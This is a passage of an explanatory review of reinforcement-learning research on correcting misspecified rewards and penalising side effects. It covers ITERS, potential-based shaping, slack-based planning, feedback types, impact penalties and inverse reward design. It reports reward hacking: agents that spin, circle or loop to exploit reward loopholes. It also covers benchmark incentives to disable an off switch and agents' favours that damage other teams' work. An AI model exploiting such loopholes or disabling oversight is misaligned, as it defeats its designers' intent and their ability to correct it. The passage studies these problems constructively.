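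The type of explanation probably matters as well. When the user points to the y coordinate, ITERS keeps the car's sideways positions from the marked stretch almost exactly, adding random noise with a standard deviation of just 0.001, and randomises the other features. If the user marks a car weaving between the two left lanes, ITERS therefore generates no examples of weaving between the two right lanes. In the inventory task, a week can contain six or seven orders in eight arrangements, and the user's rule covers all eight. A rule that counted lane changes would similarly have covered weaving between any lanes on the highway, and ITERS allows such rules. Gajcin and colleagues did not try one there, so their results cannot separate the effect of the task's difficulty from that of the type of explanation.

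The counts also cannot be compared directly, because the highway user marks every bad stretch among the ten trajectories, while the grid user marks at most one per round. An agent that turns for 50 steps produces 47 overlapping runs of four turns, or 470 across ten trajectories, so a grid user who marked them all would have passed the highway's total in the first round. The inventory user is also supposed to mark every bad week. A 14-day episode contains eight overlapping weeks, so an agent that ordered daily could receive up to 80 marks in one round. An average of 4.34 over 30 rounds means either the agent seldom ordered that often or ITERS counted overlapping weeks together.

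### Why the correction has to change the best policy

Most research on reward shaping, the practice of adding extra rewards to guide learning, aims to leave the best policy unchanged. Researchers assume the specified reward is correct and add the extra rewards only to help the agent find that policy sooner. The standard method is potential-based shaping, which adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) for each move. Ng, Harada and Russell proved in 1999 that this doesn't change the best policy. Bahrpeyma (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, restates their theorem and its converse, that any other reward added to individual moves, apart from a rescaling of the original reward, will change the best policy in some environment.

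An early failure motivated the theorem. Researchers rewarded a simulated cyclist for progress towards a goal, and it learned to ride in circles and collect the reward repeatedly. Potential-based shaping prevents this because completing a loop earns no net shaping reward. For the same reason, it cannot correct an agent that is already going in circles.

Four turns take the agent from s₀, facing up, through s₁, s₂ and s₃ and back to s₀. Without discounting, the shaping rewards around this loop add up to

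[Φ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + [Φ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + [Φ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + [Φ(s₀) − Φ(s₃)] = 0

Each potential appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so the sum is zero whatever values the designer chooses. A potential could penalise turning from up to right, but the agent would get those points back by the time it faced up again. ITERS can penalise spinning because its correction doesn't have to sum to zero over a full circle. Once the agent has made three turns in a row, it loses 4λm points for every further full circle.

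With discounting, the terms in the middle still cancel, but the two ends no longer match:

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + γ³[γΦ(s₀) − Φ(s₃)] = (γ⁴ − 1)Φ(s₀)

At γ = 0.99, this is about −0.039 × Φ(s₀), so with a potential of 10, a full circle loses about 0.39 points. But this doesn't reduce spinning's advantage over walking to the goal, because shaping subtracts the same total from both. Over a trajectory of T steps, the total is γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀). If the agent spins forever, the first term shrinks to zero and the total approaches −10. If it walks to the goal, where the potential is 0, the total is also −10.

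Wiewiora (2003), in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization Are Equivalent*, shows that an agent that learns a table of action values with potential-based shaping makes the same updates as an agent without shaping whose table starts with the potentials already in it. The potential changes the agent's initial guesses, but later experience with the specified reward corrects them, so shaping of this kind cannot repair a reward that favours spinning.

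The guarantee can fail when episodes end at a time limit. *Exploiting Multiple Abstractions in Episodic RL via Reward Shaping* (2023) explains that shaping can change the best policy if an episode stops in a state whose potential is not zero. In the turning grid, this can help. If the potential is minus the number of forward steps left, with no discounting, the trip gains 8 points from shaping and returns 1, while spinning still returns 0, so walking becomes the better choice. The shaping does not penalise spinning. It adds 8 points for arriving from that corner, as a larger goal reward would. Designers usually restore the guarantee by setting the potential to zero whenever an episode ends, but the spinning agent then also gains 8 points at the time limit and is again 7 points ahead.

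A correction without the potential-based form can reward loops as well as penalise them. Khabibullaev and Dandekar (2026), in *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance*, tested a bonus for getting closer to the goal that had no matching penalty for moving away. An agent can collect such a bonus indefinitely by stepping back and forth between two cells. They trained 20 agents with it on two MiniGrid tasks, in which the agent had to find the only gap in a line of wall or lava. None learned either task, and when the agents took the actions they rated highest, they looped in almost every episode. With the same distance measure in potential-based form, the average final success rate was 97 percent with walls and 61 percent with lava.

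Potential-based shaping did not always prevent loops. Khabibullaev and Dandekar also tried a potential based on the shortest path around the walls, with agents that could see only a five-by-five area. Three of ten runs got stuck in loops and never learned, although all ten runs without shaping succeeded. Shaping with this potential gives a small bonus at every step, even for turning on the spot. The researchers shifted the potential so that the bonus became a small penalty, but two of ten runs still failed.

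### Penalties for steps the agent does not remember

The ITERS correction depends on the last few steps, but the agent in the grid observes only its position, its direction and the position of the goal. It therefore cannot distinguish its second turn in a row from its tenth, although only the tenth is penalised. According to *Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Reward Machines* (2025), the key assumption of the standard reinforcement learning model is that rewards are Markovian, meaning that they depend only on the current state and action. An agent that does not detect that its rewards depend on earlier events will behave suboptimally, according to *Reinforcement Learning with Non-Markovian Rewards* (2019), which gives the example of a robot that earns a reward for bringing coffee only if someone asked for it earlier.

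In the grid, the mismatch does little damage. An agent that spins for 50 steps incurs the penalty on 94 percent of its turns, so each turn appears to carry an average penalty of 0.94λm. After two marks with λ = 0.1, this is 0.188 points, above the threshold of 0.143 for a plain penalty on turns. The agent may wrongly predict a penalty for the single turn on its trip too, but not one large enough to make spinning the better choice. The rule also does not forbid anything useful, since three turns are enough to face any direction.

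The mismatch matters more on the highway, where the car may change lanes at most twice in five steps. The agent observes the position and speed of its own car and of the four nearest vehicles, but not its recent lane changes, so it cannot tell when it has reached the limit. It can learn to change lanes less in general, but it may then give up harmless changes and still make a third one in quick succession. Gajcin and colleagues plot the average number of lane changes, which would not distinguish this behaviour from keeping to the limit.

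In the inventory task, the agent does not observe how often it has ordered this week, but it does observe its stock, which partly substitutes for memory. If it buys 60 items whenever it has fewer than 30 left, it will order roughly every other day and stay well within the limit of five orders a week without counting them.

The general remedy is to add the missing information to the state. For the turning rule, the agent needs a counter of the turns it has just made, with the values zero, one, two, and three or more. The grid has 100 combinations of cell and direction, so the counter raises the number of states to 400 for each goal position. *Reward Machines* (2020) describes the general version, in which a small automaton tracks what the agent does and the automaton's current state is added to the agent's state. This works for any pattern that an automaton with a fixed number of states can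 recognise, such as four turns in a row, but not for counts without an upper limit.

*Planning and Learning for Non-markovian Negative Side Effects Using Finite State Controllers* (Srivastava, Saisubramanian and colleagues, 2023) presents an algorithm that learns such a memory from labelled trajectories. In the paper's example, a self-driving car is allowed to speed through a puddle occasionally, but not to keep splashing pedestrians. Each trajectory is labelled with the severity of its side effects as a whole. The algorithm uses these labels to learn a small controller whose nodes summarise the trip so far. The controller's current node is added to the state, so the planner can take into account how much splashing has already happened. The designer has to provide the features that the controller tracks, such as puddles, pedestrians and high speed. Srivastava and colleagues warn that adding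 the history directly to the state instead can make the original planning problem too large to solve.

They then limit the side effects with constraints instead of subtracting points. The user sets a maximum expected frequency for each category of side effect, and a slack, which is the amount of specified return the agent may give up to stay within those limits. This suits a car whose reward is mostly right, but the turning agent's specified return is 7 points higher for standing still than for making the trip. To get the agent to make the trip, the user would have to allow a slack of at least 7 points, a large loss on the only measure the designer has written down. ITERS doesn't limit how much specified return the agent may give up, so it can override the specified reward completely.

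### Three turns and a step

Even with a perfectly learned penalty on four turns in a row, the agent can still waste time, for example by making three turns, taking one step and starting again.

The agent starts in the bottom left corner facing up, turns right and steps right. Three clockwise turns leave it facing up, and it steps up. Three more leave it facing left, and it steps left. Another three leave it facing down, and it steps back into the corner. It can keep circling these four cells without ever making four turns in a row. It needs no memory to do this, because its position and direction always determine its next action.

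In a 20-step episode, an agent that circles takes five forward steps and gets a return of −5. The trip to the far corner returns −7, so circling is the better policy under the corrected reward, however many times the user has marked four turns in a row. In a 50-step episode, circling requires at least 12 forward steps, so the trip is better. Circling is better whenever the limit is 27 steps or fewer.

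The number of marks would not reveal the loophole. With 20 steps and λ = 0.1, spinning loses 3.4 points after two marks and 5.1 after three, so the third mark makes spinning lose more points than circling. Gajcin and colleagues also report an average of three marks. But their agent performed about as well as the one trained on the true reward, which suggests that their limit was long enough to avoid the loophole. The second network may also have closed the loophole by accident, because if it penalised nearly everything, it would have penalised circling too.

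A person would notice the agent circling and mark that too. The simulated user would not, because its rule never changes. But further marks make the rule increasingly strict. If the penalties rule out three turns in a row, the agent can alternate two turns with a step. This takes six forward steps out of 20 and returns −6, which is still better than the trip. Only a penalty on two turns in a row makes the trip the best policy, and that also penalises an agent that has to turn round because the goal is behind it. A plain penalty of 0.4 points per turn avoids these problems. The trip then returns −7.4, compared with −8 for spinning and −11 for circling with three turns at a time.

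The user in this example correctly identifies every bad trajectory. The problem is the explanation, which describes one way of failing to reach the goal, although the user's complaint is that the agent does not reach it. ITERS lets users mark only unwanted behaviour, so they cannot mark a successful trajectory as behaviour to repeat.

### A simulated user who already knows the rule

Gajcin and colleagues tested ITERS only with simulated users and leave a user study to future work. The simulated users mark every bad stretch they are supposed to, never mark a good one and always give the right explanation. In the inventory task, that explanation is a formula, COUNT(ACTION > 0) > 5. Anyone who can write this formula could add it to the reward function as a penalty and would only have to choose the penalty's size. The experiments do not include the kind of person ITERS would help most, someone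 who can see that a car is driving badly but cannot say exactly why.

Real users would also have to choose λ without an agent trained on the true reward, which Gajcin and colleagues used to judge their results when they adjusted λ by hand. The choice matters, since λ = 0.05 was too small in the grid and λ = 1 was too small on the highway. Users could only try several values and watch how their agent behaves, which requires more training and marking than the reported averages include.

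Later work partly fills the gap. *Reinforcement Learning From Imperfect Corrective Actions And Proxy Rewards* (2024) trains agents on a specified reward together with corrections to individual actions. Its experiments with Atari games and highway driving include both human and simulated labellers. However, the labellers have to name a better action, and ITERS is meant not to require that kind of knowledge.

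Gajcin and colleagues are too broad in calling ITERS the first method in which human feedback may contradict the environment's reward and correct it. In *Trial without Error*, Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017) had already trained Atari agents with large penalties based on a person's judgements of which actions were catastrophic. In Road Runner, one of their games, agents can earn extra points by dying at the right moment and replaying part of the first level, so a penalty for dying there contradicts the game's reward. Srivastava and colleagues had also used labels on whole trajectories to learn to predict side effects that the reward leaves out, although they limit these effects with constraints instead of a penalty. The narrower contribution of ITERS is to combine marks on stretches of behaviour with explanations that multiply each mark into thousands of examples, and with a penalty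 that grows each time the user has to complain again.

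## Boxes, rugs and vases: learning a penalty for side effects

Unlike the turning agent, a robot can finish its task and still damage something on the way. *Avoiding Negative Side Effects of Autonomous Systems in the Open World* (Saisubramanian, Kamar and Zilberstein, 2022) describes a robot that has to push a box from one place to another as quickly as possible. Its model of the room includes everything it needs for this, such as where the box is and how long each move takes, but not the effect of pushing a box over a rug. The quickest route crosses a rug, so the robot takes it and dirties the rug.

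They define negative side effects as "undesired, unmodeled effects of an agent's actions", so a dirty rug counts as one only because the designer left dirt out of the reward function. If the designer had penalised dirt and the robot had still crossed the rug because the way round was too long, the dirt would be part of a trade-off the designer had accepted.

A side effect is avoidable if at least one policy completes the task without causing it, and unavoidable if no policy does. The same robot can face either kind depending on the room, since it can go round a small rug but not a fitted carpet. Saisubramanian and colleagues give the example of an unavoidable side effect in which a car has to splash through puddles because every road to its destination has them.

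The definition doesn't account for the length of the harmless route. A rug counts as avoidable even if going around it takes ten times as long as crossing it, and many users would rather have some dirt on the rug than wait that long. The robot needs information about how long a detour its user will accept.

### The task first and the rug second

The robot collects feedback about side effects, learns to predict a penalty for each action in each state, and then plans again using the penalty. It gives the specified reward priority instead of adding the penalty to it. It uses the penalty only to choose between policies whose specified return is within a certain slack of the best possible. The user chooses the slack, as in Srivastava and colleagues' method for the car that splashes pedestrians.

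Suppose each step costs 1 point, the route over the rug takes 10 steps and the detour takes 14.

| Slack | Longest trip allowed | Robot's route |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 steps | Over the rug |
| 3 | 13 steps | Over the rug |
| 4 | 14 steps | Detour |

With a slack of 4, the robot takes the detour whether it has learned a penalty of 0.1 or 1,000, because the detour is within the limit and causes less harm. The user therefore only has to decide how much longer this trip may take, not how many steps a clean rug is worth in general. If the robot added the penalty to its reward, as the marking method for the turning agent does, it would take the detour only if the penalty for crossing the rug came to more than 4 points.

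With a slack of 3, however, the robot crosses the rug even if the penalty is 1,000. Saisubramanian and colleagues therefore consider task-first planning, which is meant for side effects such as dirt and splashes, unsuitable for safety-critical harm.

The robot can also calculate the slack it needs. It finds the best route (10 steps), forbids every action it knows to cause a side effect, and plans again (14 steps). The difference of 4 is the smallest slack that lets it avoid all of these side effects. If no route is left, the side effect is unavoidable, and the user has to choose a slack by hand.

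The robot will give up any amount of specified return within the slack to reduce side effects, however small the reduction. If a 12-step route crossed only one corner of the rug, a robot with a slack of 4 would still take two more steps to avoid it. Saisubramanian and colleagues acknowledge that users may often not want this trade.

The planning rule also doesn't match the definition of slack, because it limits each action while the definition applies to the whole trip. In every state, the robot may only consider actions that lose at most (1 − γ)δ compared with the best one, where δ is the slack. This ensures that the losses never add up to more than δ, but it would rule out the detour in the example. At γ = 0.95, a slack of 4 allows a loss of 0.2 per action. Moving away from the goal when it is ten steps away loses about 1.17, because the robot later needs another step to make up for it.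 A detour of four extra steps would therefore require a slack of more than 23. In the experiments, harm tended to fall as the slack approached the calculated value, so the code presumably applied the limit less strictly.

### What each kind of feedback teaches the robot

Saisubramanian and colleagues tested the method in two simulated tasks on grids of 15 by 15 cells, with five maps for each. In the box-pushing task, the penalty is 10 for pushing the box over a surface where it causes severe harm and 5 for one where the harm is mild. In the driving task, a car loses 2 points per step at low speed and 1 at high speed. Driving through a puddle at high speed carries a penalty of 5, or 10 if a pedestrian is nearby.

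The robot learns penalties from a few features of the state, rather than separately for every cell. It does this by training a random forest, a model that averages the predictions of many decision trees. In box pushing, the features are whether the robot is pushing the box and what surface it is on, so one piece of feedback about pushing a box over a rug applies to every rug in the room.

The table shows the types of feedback they compared. Unless the robot receives exact penalties, it records a penalty of 0 for an acceptable action and 10, the largest in the task, for an unacceptable one.

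| Feedback | What happens | Main bias |
|---|---|---|
| Exact penalty | The person gives the penalty for randomly chosen actions | None from sampling, but few people could name the number |
| Strict approval | The person rejects every harmful action from a random selection | Mild harm looks severe |
| Lenient approval | The person rejects only severely harmful actions | Mild harm looks harmless |
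| Correction | The person watches the robot, stops it and names a better action | Every other action in that state looks harmful |
| Demonstration mismatch | The person does the task, and the robot marks its own action as harmful wherever it would have acted differently | No data from places the person avoids |
| Exploration | The robot tries random actions in a simulator that returns penalties | Most data come from near the robot's usual route |

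When harm was avoidable, corrections reduced it with the fewest samples. Exact penalties and strict approval also reduced harm considerably, but took about 500 queries. Lenient approval did less well because the robot never learned about mild harm. Demonstrations were better than no feedback, but did not reliably solve the problem even when the robot received more of them. Exploration worked within a reasonable number of runs, with little difference between choosing random actions 10, 50 or 90 percent of the time.

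The biases explain much of this. A correction leads the robot to label many harmless actions as harmful. If one of four moves damages the rug and the person names one of the other three, the robot also records 10 for the remaining two. But the robot needs only one good action in each state, and the correction supplies it.

Demonstrations have a less obvious flaw. A careful person never pushes the box onto the rug, so the robot gets no examples of pushing on a rug. The robot's route would first differ from the person's one cell earlier, on bare floor, where the person turns off and the robot would have gone straight on. The robot may therefore learn that pushing a box over bare floor is harmful. It will also record harm where the person chose a different, equally short route.

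The random methods covered much more of the grid than exploration did. Exploration still worked because the robot mostly needs to know about harm near the route it would normally take. A large change to the task, such as a new goal on the other side of the room, could make that knowledge much less useful.

The ranking changed when harm was unavoidable, which Saisubramanian and colleagues tested only in box pushing, with a slack of 15 percent of the task's cost. Strict approval got worse because it gives mild and severe surfaces the same penalty of 10, which doesn't help a robot that must cross one or the other choose the milder one. Demonstrations did about as well as most other methods here. The best type of feedback therefore depends partly on whether a harmless route exists, which the user may not know in advance.

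When the researchers raised the slack from 40 to 100 percent of the calculated value, harm tended to fall and the task's cost barely changed. But the calculated slack was typically within 15 percent of the task's cost, while the detour in the example above adds 40 percent. The test maps mostly had short detours, so the results are weaker evidence about rooms where the harmless route is long.

The method fails if the robot cannot perceive what causes the harm. The researchers removed the surface type from the box-pushing robot's features, leaving only whether it was pushing the box. The feedback it received then seemed contradictory, because pushing the box was harmful in some places but not in others, and its performance suffered. Such a robot can only learn an average penalty for pushing. That penalty is the same on every route of the same length, so it gives the robot no reason to avoid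 the rug.

The penalty must also apply to a single action in a single state, so the method does not cover harm that depends on a sequence of actions, such as a third lane change within five steps, or harm that several robots cause together. *Mitigating Side Effects in Multi-Agent Systems Using Blame Assignment* (Rustagi and Saisubramanian, 2024) extends task-first planning to multiple robots by dividing the joint penalty into a share for each robot, which lets them plan separately.

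Saisubramanian and colleagues also propose letting a person rearrange the room when the reduction in harm outweighs the effort. If each trip causes 30 points of harm by dirtying the rug, and rolling up the rug takes 12 points of effort, the person gains 18 points on the first trip alone. The robot does not have to learn anything about rugs, and the change can remove side effects that were unavoidable in the old room.

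### Choosing which question to ask

If each type of feedback has its own bias, a robot could combine several types. *Adaptive querying for reward learning from human feedback* (Anand et al., 2026) presents a method that chooses both which states to ask about and the format of the question. In the paper's example, a robot arm carries a block to a bin past a cardboard box and a glass bowl. Hitting the box is a mild harm, and hitting the bowl is a severe one. A person might be willing to correct the arm near the bowl but only want to answer yes or no elsewhere.

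The method repeats four steps:

1. Group states with similar features, such as all the states with a fragile obstacle.
2. Pick states from every group, with more from groups where recent feedback contradicted the robot's predictions.
3. Choose a feedback format and ask the person about those states.
4. Retrain the model that predicts harm, again a random forest.

It stops when it has used up its budget for questions or when predictions and feedback are close enough.

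The robot measures the contradiction in step 2 with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. Take a state with four possible actions. The robot predicted that all four were harmless, and the person then marked one as severely harmful. The predicted shares of harmless, mild and severe actions are (1, 0, 0), and the shares after feedback are (0.75, 0, 0.25). The divergence is

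D = Σ p log(p / q)

where p is a share after feedback and q the predicted share. In this example, which comes from the paper, q is 0 for severe harm, so the formula gives infinity. The code presumably replaces zeros with a small number. With predicted shares of 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01, D is about 0.60. If the robot had predicted the shares correctly, D would be 0, and it would have less reason to ask about similar states.

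The measure misses some errors because it compares only the shares. For example, the robot might predict that moving left is severely harmful and moving right is harmless, when the opposite is true. One action in four is severe in both the prediction and the truth, so D is 0 even though the robot is wrong about which action to avoid.

To choose a format, the robot considers its information gain, the probability that the person will answer and the effort involved. Suppose corrections have a gain of 0.6, a 50 percent chance of an answer and an effort of 3, while approvals have a gain of 0.2, a 90 percent chance and an effort of 1. Their scores are

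corrections: 0.6 × 0.5 / 3 = 0.10

approvals: 0.2 × 0.9 / 1 = 0.18

so the robot asks for approval. A bonus for formats it has seldom used ensures that it also tries the others. The gain is the remaining gap between the person's labels and the retrained model's predictions, so the robot favours formats whose answers the model has not yet absorbed.

The robot converts its predictions of no harm, mild harm and severe harm into penalties of 0, 5 and 10. It no longer uses slack but adds the penalties to the task reward with equal weight, so their sizes now affect its choices. If a rug takes one step to cross, the robot will accept a detour of four extra steps to avoid even mild harm. If the detour takes six extra steps, it will cross a mildly sensitive rug but still go round a severely sensitive one.

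Anand and colleagues tested the method in simulation, where a program answered the robot's questions. In the navigation task, the robot has to cross grass, which counts as mild harm, or grass with puddles, which counts as severe harm, to reach its destination. In the vase task, breaking a vase on carpet is mild harm and breaking it on a hard floor is severe. Some harm is unavoidable in both tasks. In the third task, the robot can avoid harm by wrapping a box before pushing it through a hazard zone. With their method, the robot consistently caused about as little harm as with the alternatives, or less.

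The table gives the average cost of completing each task, with standard errors, from an earlier version of the study.

| Task | Uncorrected robot | Robot told all the penalties | Adaptive querying |
|---|---|---|---|
| Navigation | 36.11 ± 1.39 | 51.37 ± 2.69 | 49.18 ± 13.67 |
| Vase | 36.0 ± 2.89 | 54.46 ± 6.70 | 63.0 ± 0.73 |
| Box pushing | 39.82 ± 5.44 | 44.62 ± 9.97 | 46.17 ± 0.86 |

The column order in the original and the columns' "unavoidable" label show that the middle row is the vase task. "Box pushing" is the task with the wrapped box, not the rug task that Saisubramanian and colleagues used.

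The researchers are generous in concluding that their method reduces harm without substantially affecting the task, since the cost rose by 36 percent in navigation and 75 percent in the vase task. But the cost also rose by 42 and 51 percent for the robot that knew all the penalties, so most of the increase seems to come from avoiding harm in these environments and not from a failure of learning. The navigation figure is also very uncertain, because its standard error is larger than the increase.

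### Thirty people and a robot arm

Anand and colleagues also tested the method with 30 people and a real robot arm, which had to deliver a soft toy and a rigid box past obstacles. Each person trained the arm under four conditions.

| Method | Average penalty | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Adaptive querying | 3.83 | 1.21 |
| Earlier method that adapts only the format | 5.00 | 0.00 |
| Adaptive format, random states | 11.55 | 1.57 |
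| Demonstrations only | 10.50 | 0.37 |

The difference between choosing states carefully and choosing them at random is large. The advantage over the earlier method is about one standard error, so it could easily be chance. That method had a standard error of zero, so the arm ended with the same penalty of 5 in every session. People also found approvals less demanding than demonstrations, with average workload ratings of 2.11 and 2.62 on a seven-point scale.

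The method assumes that human feedback is "immediate and accurate, when available". It allows for people who do not answer, but not for people who answer late or wrongly, and one wrong label can spread to every state with the same features. The arm study involved real people, but they first saw examples of safe and harmful movements, and the researchers had already decided which collisions were mild or severe. The study therefore tested whether people can pass on a standard they have been shown. A household where two people disagree about the rug would be a harder test. Anand and colleagues leave biased feedback to future work.

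### Penalties that need no feedback

A robot could instead avoid side effects by trying not to change its surroundings much. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, consider a robot whose shortest route runs through a vase. Nobody tells it that vases matter. It compares the current state with a baseline, such as the state the world would be in if the robot had done nothing, and receives

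specified reward − β × deviation from the baseline

where β sets the strength of the penalty. Their measure of deviation, relative reachability, is the average loss in the robot's ability to reach other states:

d(s; s′) = (1/|S|) Σₓ max(R(s′; x) − R(s; x), 0)

Here s is the current state, s′ is the baseline, |S| is the number of states, and R(s; x) is how easily the robot can get from s to x. In the simplest version, R is 1 if the robot can reach x from s and 0 otherwise.

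Suppose a room has ten cells, with a vase in one of them. The robot can stand in nine cells while the vase is intact and in all ten once it has broken the vase, which makes 19 states. It can reach all 19 while the vase is intact. After breaking the vase, it can never get back to the nine states with an intact vase, so the deviation is 9/19, or about 0.47. Going round the vase leaves every state within reach, so the deviation is 0. If the detour takes two extra steps at 1 point each, the robot goes round if β is above about 4.2.

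The same penalty applies to breaking eggs for an omelette. Krakovna and colleagues rely on the task reward to distinguish this from breaking a vase. The reward for the omelette should outweigh the penalty for breaking the eggs, but a small saving in time should not outweigh the penalty for breaking the vase.

Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, measure something broader. Attainable utility preservation gives the agent a set of extra reward functions and penalises actions that change how well it could do on them. The penalty for action a in state s is

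λ × Σᵢ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)| / Σᵢ Qᵢ(s, ∅)

where Qᵢ is the best return the agent could get on extra reward function i after its next action, ∅ is the action of doing nothing, and λ sets the strength. A broken vase affects any reward function that involves vases. The extra functions need not resemble what the person wants. Turner and colleagues generated them at random, and five were enough to prevent side effects in their small grids.

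The result depends heavily on the details of the penalty. Turner and colleagues tested several versions on five problems, in which the agent should not push a crate irretrievably into a corner, bump into a person, disable its off switch, put a rescued vase back on a conveyor belt, or block a pallet that was moving anyway.

| Penalty | Crate | Person | Off switch | Vase | Pallet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
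| None | Fails | Fails | Fails | Passes | Passes |
| Relative reachability | Passes | Passes | Fails | Fails | Passes |
| Attainable utility, full version | Passes | Passes | Passes | Passes | Passes |
| Compared with the starting state | Passes | Passes | Fails | Passes | Fails |
| Compared with never having acted | Passes | Passes | Passes | Fails | Passes |
| Counting only losses | Passes | Passes | Fails | Passes | Passes |

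The last three rows are versions of attainable utility preservation with one change each. An agent that compares the world with its starting state tries to prevent changes it did not cause. In a similar test by Krakovna and colleagues, it took sushi off a conveyor belt before a customer could eat it. An agent that compares the world with one in which it never acted has a reason to undo its own work. It rescues the vase, collects the reward and puts the vase back on the belt, because the vase would have broken if the agent had not acted. The full version compares each action with doing nothing for one step, which removes both incentives. Turner and colleagues expect relative reachability to pass all five tests with the same changes, and Krakovna and colleagues also adopted the step-by-step comparison.

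This comparison only works if doing nothing is safe. Krakovna and colleagues point out that a driverless car on a winding road would crash if it did nothing, so a penalty based on that comparison would not discourage it from spilling coffee in the car.

### Wanted changes

These measures do not distinguish good changes from bad ones. If a robot cleans a stain that it could not put back, it can no longer reach any state with a stained rug. Relative reachability penalises this just as it penalises making a stain that the robot could not remove. Attainable utility preservation penalises gains as well as losses, so that the agent has no incentive to keep its options open by disabling its off switch. Krakovna and colleagues note that penalising gains can impede desirable changes more than penalising losses alone.

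*Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans, 2021) gives the example of a chemical plant whose controller is penalized for the mass of waste it releases. Suppose that one reaction releases 10 kilograms of oxygen and another releases 2 kilograms of poison, with the same output. Because the penalty depends only on mass, it is lower for the poison, and the controller chooses that reaction at every penalty strength λ, unless λ is so large that the controller shuts down the plant.

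Even when a penalty measures side effects sensibly, its strength, λ, can be hard to set. In the grids of Turner and colleagues, reaching the goal ends the episode, so the agent can no longer earn the extra rewards. The penalty for finishing is therefore exactly λ, and the agent receives 1 − λ for reaching the goal, or 0.33 at their default λ of 0.67. If λ is above 1, the agent never finishes, much like the turning agent. Turner and colleagues suggest starting with a high λ and lowering it until the agent does something useful. Lindner and colleagues object that the useful range can be very narrow, so a designer who lowers λ in fixed steps might go straight from an agent that does nothing to one that causes harm.

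*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) adjusts λ while the agent is running, with statistical guarantees on the long-run rate of undesirable outcomes. This probably removes much of the guesswork, but the method still needs a form of feedback, because someone or something has to identify the undesirable outcomes.

A more specific penalty does not necessarily solve the problem. *The Helpful Agent Problem* (2026) studies language-model agents that do each other favours, some of which damage the work of an absent team. A penalty on harmful favours reduced the share that caused damage from 43.9 to 24.1 percent in cases designed as traps. It also reduced the share of favours the agents granted from 77.5 to 70.5 percent. This drop looks too small to explain the whole reduction in harm, so the agents probably also found safer ways to help. Automatic reports of the errors their edits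 had caused elsewhere seemed to help them find safer ways while still granting favours.

It is still unclear whether penalties without feedback work better than learned ones. Saisubramanian and colleagues compared their method with a version of relative reachability in which they had replaced the measure of deviation with one based on a learned model of harm. This version did poorly at every feedback budget, but because of the change, the result is only weak evidence about the original. With a perfect model of harm, the same version sometimes did nearly as well as a robot that knew all the penalties.

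Lindner and colleagues suggest combining the two approaches by having the robot ask a person about an action with a high impact score instead of penalising it. A robot would stop and ask before pushing a box over a rug or removing a stain. The answers would tell it which change was wanted, and it would not need to ask about the many actions that change nothing important. The chemical plant would still be a problem if the controller asked only about large amounts of waste, because 2 kilograms of poison might never prompt a question.

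## Lava and other features the designer never mentioned

A robot can also work out where to be careful from the conditions in which its designer tested the reward function. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use the example of Alice, an engineer whose robot has to drive to a pot of gold. She expects it to meet lawns and dirt paths, so she rewards it for reaching the gold quickly and keeping off the grass. The robot behaves well in all her tests. But Alice never thought of lava, so the robot drives into the lava it later finds on its shortest route.

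Inverse reward design treats the specified reward as evidence about the true reward. Alice, the designer, included dirt and grass in her tests, so she would have noticed if the robot had handled them badly. Her tests did not include lava, so the robot would have behaved the same in them whatever weight she had given lava.

### What the specified reward is evidence of

The method assumes that a designer is more likely to write a reward function the better it works, by the true reward, in the environment she designed it for. As a formula,

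P(w̃ | w) ∝ exp(β w·φ̃)

Here w̃ stands for the weights Alice wrote and w for a candidate set of true weights. φ̃ is the average feature counts of a robot that follows w̃ in the design environment, and β is how good Alice is at writing rewards. Bayes' rule turns this into a probability for each candidate:

P(w | w̃) ∝ P(w) × exp(β w·φ̃) / Z(w)

P(w) is the prior, the candidate's probability before the robot takes Alice's reward into account. Z(w) is the sum of the same exponential over every reward function she could have written.

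Suppose her test map has two routes to the gold, six steps on dirt or four steps that cross two cells of grass. Each step costs 1 point. Alice subtracts 2 points per grass cell, so the robot takes the dirt route. Assume that her only alternative was a reward with no grass penalty, which would have sent the robot over the grass, and that β is 1. If the true penalty for grass is also 2 points, the dirt route is worth −6 and the shortcut −8, leaving out the gold. The probability that she would write the reward she did is then

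e⁻⁶ / (e⁻⁶ + e⁻⁸) = 0.88

If she does not mind grass, the shortcut is worth −4 and the probability is 0.12. A robot that started with even odds now assigns a probability of 0.88 to grass being worth avoiding.

Neither route contains lava, so the lava weight is multiplied by zero in every term. A weight of −100 explains Alice's choice exactly as well as 0 or +100, so her choice does not change the prior probabilities for the lava weight.

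Calculating Z(w) exactly would require solving a planning problem for every reward function Alice might have written. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tried two approximations. One uses a random sample of those functions. The other computes how the robot would behave in the design environment, treats this behaviour as if Alice had demonstrated it β times, and infers the reward from the demonstrations.

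### Planning for the worst candidate

If the robot plans for the average reward, its uncertainty about lava does not change its behaviour. Suppose the new map has a six-step route through one lava cell and a ten-step route around that cell, and the robot considers three lava weights equally likely.

| Lava weight | Through the lava | Around it |
|---|---|---|
| +10 | 4 | −10 |
| 0 | −6 | −10 |
| −10 | −16 | −10 |
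| Average | −6 | −10 |
| Worst case | −16 | −10 |

On average, the lava route still looks 4 points better, but a robot that compares the worst cases goes around the lava. *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a similar example, a grid in which the reward of one tile is unknown. When the agent plans with average rewards, the move towards the tile is worth 8.0 and the alternative 5.2. Subtracting two standard deviations lowers the first value to 2.7, and the agent goes around the tile.

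Hadfield-Menell and colleagues got better results by taking the worst case separately at each step than by taking it once for the whole trajectory. The robot has only a sample of candidate rewards, and a single candidate is unlikely to be the worst for every type of terrain. The results also depended on which behaviour scores zero. If staying at the start always scores zero, a very uncertain robot will stay there. Giving the average features from the training map a score of zero worked best, probably because the robot could usually still find a route like the ones it took in training.

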